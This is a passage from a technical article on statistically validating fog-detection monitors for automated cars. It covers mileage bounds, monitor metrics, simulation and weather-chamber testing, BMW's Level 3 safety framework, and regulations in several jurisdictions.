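The obvious alternative is to drive so far that unknown conditions turn up by themselves. If dangerous events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability is 5%:

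e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) trace the same formula to an automatic emergency braking example in ISO 21448.

To show that its cars have fewer than one dangerous event per 100 million kilometres of fog, a developer would have to drive test cars 300 million kilometres in fog without a single event. If 1% of their driving is in fog, the cars would have to drive 30 billion kilometres in total. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would need 300 years.

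Even Waymo's 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) would include only 3.2 million kilometres of fog if fog made up 1% of the distance. If no dangerous events occurred in that fog, the data would show only that their rate in fog is below about one per million kilometres.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system whose true event rate is half the permitted rate would average 1.5 events in 300 million kilometres, so its chance of having none is only e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%. A system ten times better than required would still fail about a quarter of the time. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer can't extend the test after a failure, because repeated attempts would raise the probability of passing an unsafe system. A test planned from the start to allow one event would require about 474 million kilometres of fog.

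The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, but the rate can change after a software update or a move from thin coastal fog to freezing fog in the mountains.

### Shortcuts and their assumptions

One shortcut is to estimate separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the system mishandles it. Suppose a car meets a stationary vehicle once every 10,000 kilometres driven in fog. To stay below one dangerous event per 100 million kilometres, it may mishandle at most one such encounter in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 encounters without a failure, some of which a developer could stage on a track. But the encounter rate is an estimate, and the staged encounters have to resemble real ones.

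Another shortcut is to test redundant sensors separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on BMW's safety framework, gives an example with three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If the car brakes when at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, the estimated probability of failure is about 11 in a million. Testing only whether the whole car stops would take about 100,000 successful stops to give the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters. Testing the sensors separately reduces the number of encounters by less if their errors are not independent, as with the two cameras in fog.

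A developer could also send test cars to places where fog is common. If fog covered 10% of the route, 3 billion kilometres would be enough instead of 30 billion, although the result would apply mainly to that region's fog. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests.

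Regulators and standards bodies have not settled on a required distance either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. That much driving is affordable, but by the calculation above, it can establish little about rare events in fog.

### What to measure in a monitor

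A monitor needs its own tests, because a car can complete millions of kilometres without meeting the conditions that its monitor is supposed to detect. Four measurements matter most:

- *Missed detections*: the share of dangerous degradations for which the monitor gives no alarm.
- *False alarms*: the number per hour or per kilometre, separately for each kind of weather.
- *Time to detection*: the delay from the start of the degradation to the alarm, including the slowest cases.
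- *Remaining risk*: the harm still expected after the car or driver responds.

The 3/n bound also applies to missed detections. A monitor that misses none of 300 independent fog cases has a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. Three hundred images of one fog bank count as one case. Testers should therefore keep each storm entirely in either the training data or the test data.

An average delay can hide dangerous cases. A monitor might take one second on average but more than six seconds in one case in 20. At 108 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in six seconds.

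Remaining risk combines the other measurements. In an invented example, a car has ten encounters per million kilometres that would end in a crash without a monitor. The monitor misses 5% of them, and the response comes too late or fails in 8% of the others. That leaves

10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08) = 1.26 crashes.

Suppose the monitor also gives 200 false alarms per million kilometres, and each has a 0.2% chance of causing a crash, for example because the car brakes in front of a lorry. This adds 0.4 crashes, for a total of 1.66. With 5,000 false alarms, the total would be 11.26, and the car would be safer without the monitor, even though the monitor's detection rate would be the same.

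### Simulation, weather chambers and injected degradation

| Method | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Millions of runs, including crashes | Sensor errors come from a model |
| Injected degradation | Clean and degraded versions of the same real scene | Artificial weather may leave tell-tale patterns |
| Weather chamber | Real sensors in repeatable fog or rain | Short distances and little traffic |
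| Track or road | Real car, weather and braking | Few dangerous cases |

Simulation is the only practical way to measure remaining risk over many crashes. Werling and colleagues describe two versions. A fast one draws random values for speeds, positions and sensor errors, then calculates whether the car crashes and how badly people are hurt. A slower one runs the car's actual software on a simulated scene with sensor errors added, drawn from the same models as in the fast version. They also recommend running some of these cases in a real vehicle and comparing the results.

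If the error model leaves out slush on the radar, neither version will show its effect. More runs will reduce the random error in the result but won't correct for the omission.

Injected-degradation tests alter recorded sensor data. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) adds seven kinds of damage to road images, including fog, blur, low light and masks that cover 5% to 60% of the image. Testers know exactly where the damage begins, so they can find the level that triggers a monitor. But a fog density of 0.5 on an artificial scale doesn't translate directly into metres of visibility.

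Testers also can't measure time to detection with single images. They need to add gradually thickening fog to a whole drive, and to all its sensors at once. A monitor may still learn to recognise the artificial fog instead of the loss of visibility. Developers can check for this by testing the monitor on real fog that they did not use for training.

A weather chamber can produce real droplets at a known density, so testers can compare two monitors under nearly the same conditions. However, a 50-metre chamber is too short for the motorway car, which needs 75 metres to stop. Testers can instead measure how well a stationary sensor detects a target in the chamber and use the result in a simulation, but they then have to make assumptions about water on the sensor at speed and how fog varies along a road.

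No test method covers everything, so developers should check whether results from different methods agree. If a monitor warns at a visibility of 80 metres in simulation but at 50 metres in a chamber, at least one test is misleading.

### When the monitor changes after approval

An adaptive monitor changes its settings as it runs, so testing it only at its original settings misses the ones it will reach later. The order of events also matters, because the monitor's thresholds when the car enters fog depend on the weather before the fog. Tests therefore need long sequences of changing weather, with the changes placed where they are likely to cause the most trouble.

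Developers can reduce this burden by approving fixed limits for the monitor's settings and testing the worst settings allowed. If the monitor passes with its most lenient threshold and slowest response, it should have fewer missed detections at other permitted settings, although stricter thresholds may cause more false alarms. A retrained model is harder to limit this way, because no single setting describes how it differs from the old one.

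A new version can first run in the background in customers' cars while the approved one remains in control. The developer then compares the alarms from both versions. This comparison can't reveal a hazard that both missed, so the developer also needs independent evidence, such as mapped road signs.

Each change also weakens the mileage evidence. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year, 1% of it in fog, and receives a new version of its monitor every month. Each version then drives about 83,000 kilometres in fog. If no dangerous events occur, the upper bound on their rate is one per 28,000 kilometres. Driving with earlier versions counts only if the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one in the same conditions.

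The car also has to record which monitor version and thresholds were active at each alarm. Without this record, investigators can't tell whether a missed fog bank came from the approved settings or from something the monitor learned later. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies a similar problem in AI tools for safety analysis, where results from different model versions can become mixed up.

### BMW's safety framework

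Werling and colleagues describe the framework that BMW used to develop its first Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Their method treats faults and functional insufficiencies together where possible, because either can cause the same dangerous behaviour and a Level 3 car has no attentive driver to correct it immediately.

The framework identifies hazardous scenarios, estimates how often they occur and how the sensors perform in them, and simulates the resulting injuries. The total risk must be lower than that of human drivers in the same conditions, with an added safety margin.

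A simplified example considers a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The invented accident statistics give human drivers 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the automated car has an average injury probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The encounter happens 0.02 times per hour, so the rate is

0.02 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

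more than seven times the human rate from this scenario alone.

The designers then have to change the system. Most of the delay comes from waiting for repeated detections, but removing that wait would cause too much false braking. Lowering the maximum speed would make the function available too rarely. They instead limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, since vehicles tend to push into its lane when their own is congested.

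This calculation largely excludes bad weather. The example system must not operate in rain, and Werling and colleagues assume that monitors detect extreme weather and trigger a takeover or a stop. This makes a collision in such weather improbable in the model, but only if the monitors work. A complete estimate would add the probability that the monitors miss heavy rain or fog, multiplied by the much higher risk of continuing to drive in those conditions.

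After release, BMW monitors customers' cars for behaviour that departs from the model. In one example, a team analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If unexpected incidents cluster on a stretch of road, predefined criteria determine when to shut the system down there. This could catch a local problem, such as low sun at a tunnel exit, within days.

Minimal risk manoeuvres only reveal cases where the car detected a problem. If the monitor fails to detect fog, the car drives on and there is no manoeuvre to analyse. Fleet monitoring therefore also needs signals that don't depend on the monitor, such as sudden driver takeovers, hard braking for objects detected late, and differences between local weather reports and the car's estimate of the weather.

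BMW reports that all parameters are within expected norms and that the system is "performing optimally". Four of the framework's developers, including one from BMW, wrote the paper, which gives no field data on kilometres driven, takeover rates or injury rates. It is good evidence of how a manufacturer can organise a safety argument, but weak evidence of the cars' safety.

### What the law requires

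ISO 21448 calls for monitoring after release, but ISO standards are not laws. Regulators are still revising the legal requirements, so the obligations depend on which version applies.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 and extended to higher speeds in 2022, covers automated lane keeping. The system must have strategies to detect conditions that reduce its sensor range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, so it has to drive safely for that long even as the weather worsens. Manufacturers must also monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority.

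EU Regulation 2022/1426, one of the rules that Zhu's test methods aim to satisfy, requires fully automated vehicles to recognise the boundaries of their ODD, anticipate leaving it and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when they reach its limits. The conditions they must recognise include precipitation, fog and light. The manufacturer must also report safety-relevant occurrences involving vehicles in service.

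The United States has no comparable federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls after sale, as it did with Tesla's visibility monitor and Waymo's response to floods. NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS, the most serious within five days. States can add conditions and withdraw permission, as California did for Waymo's freeway driving.

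In China, 2021 guidance from the industry ministry requires an automated car to detect system failures, recognise whether it still meets its design operating conditions, and reach a minimal risk state when necessary. Companies must report serious safety problems. A mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a data recorder for automated driving.

The UN, EU and Chinese texts require a car to detect that it is leaving its permitted conditions, but they set no general maximum for the share of fog banks a monitor may miss. The US crash reports can't show what share monitors actually miss, because most missed fog banks don't lead to a crash, and the reports don't include the distance each fleet drove in fog.
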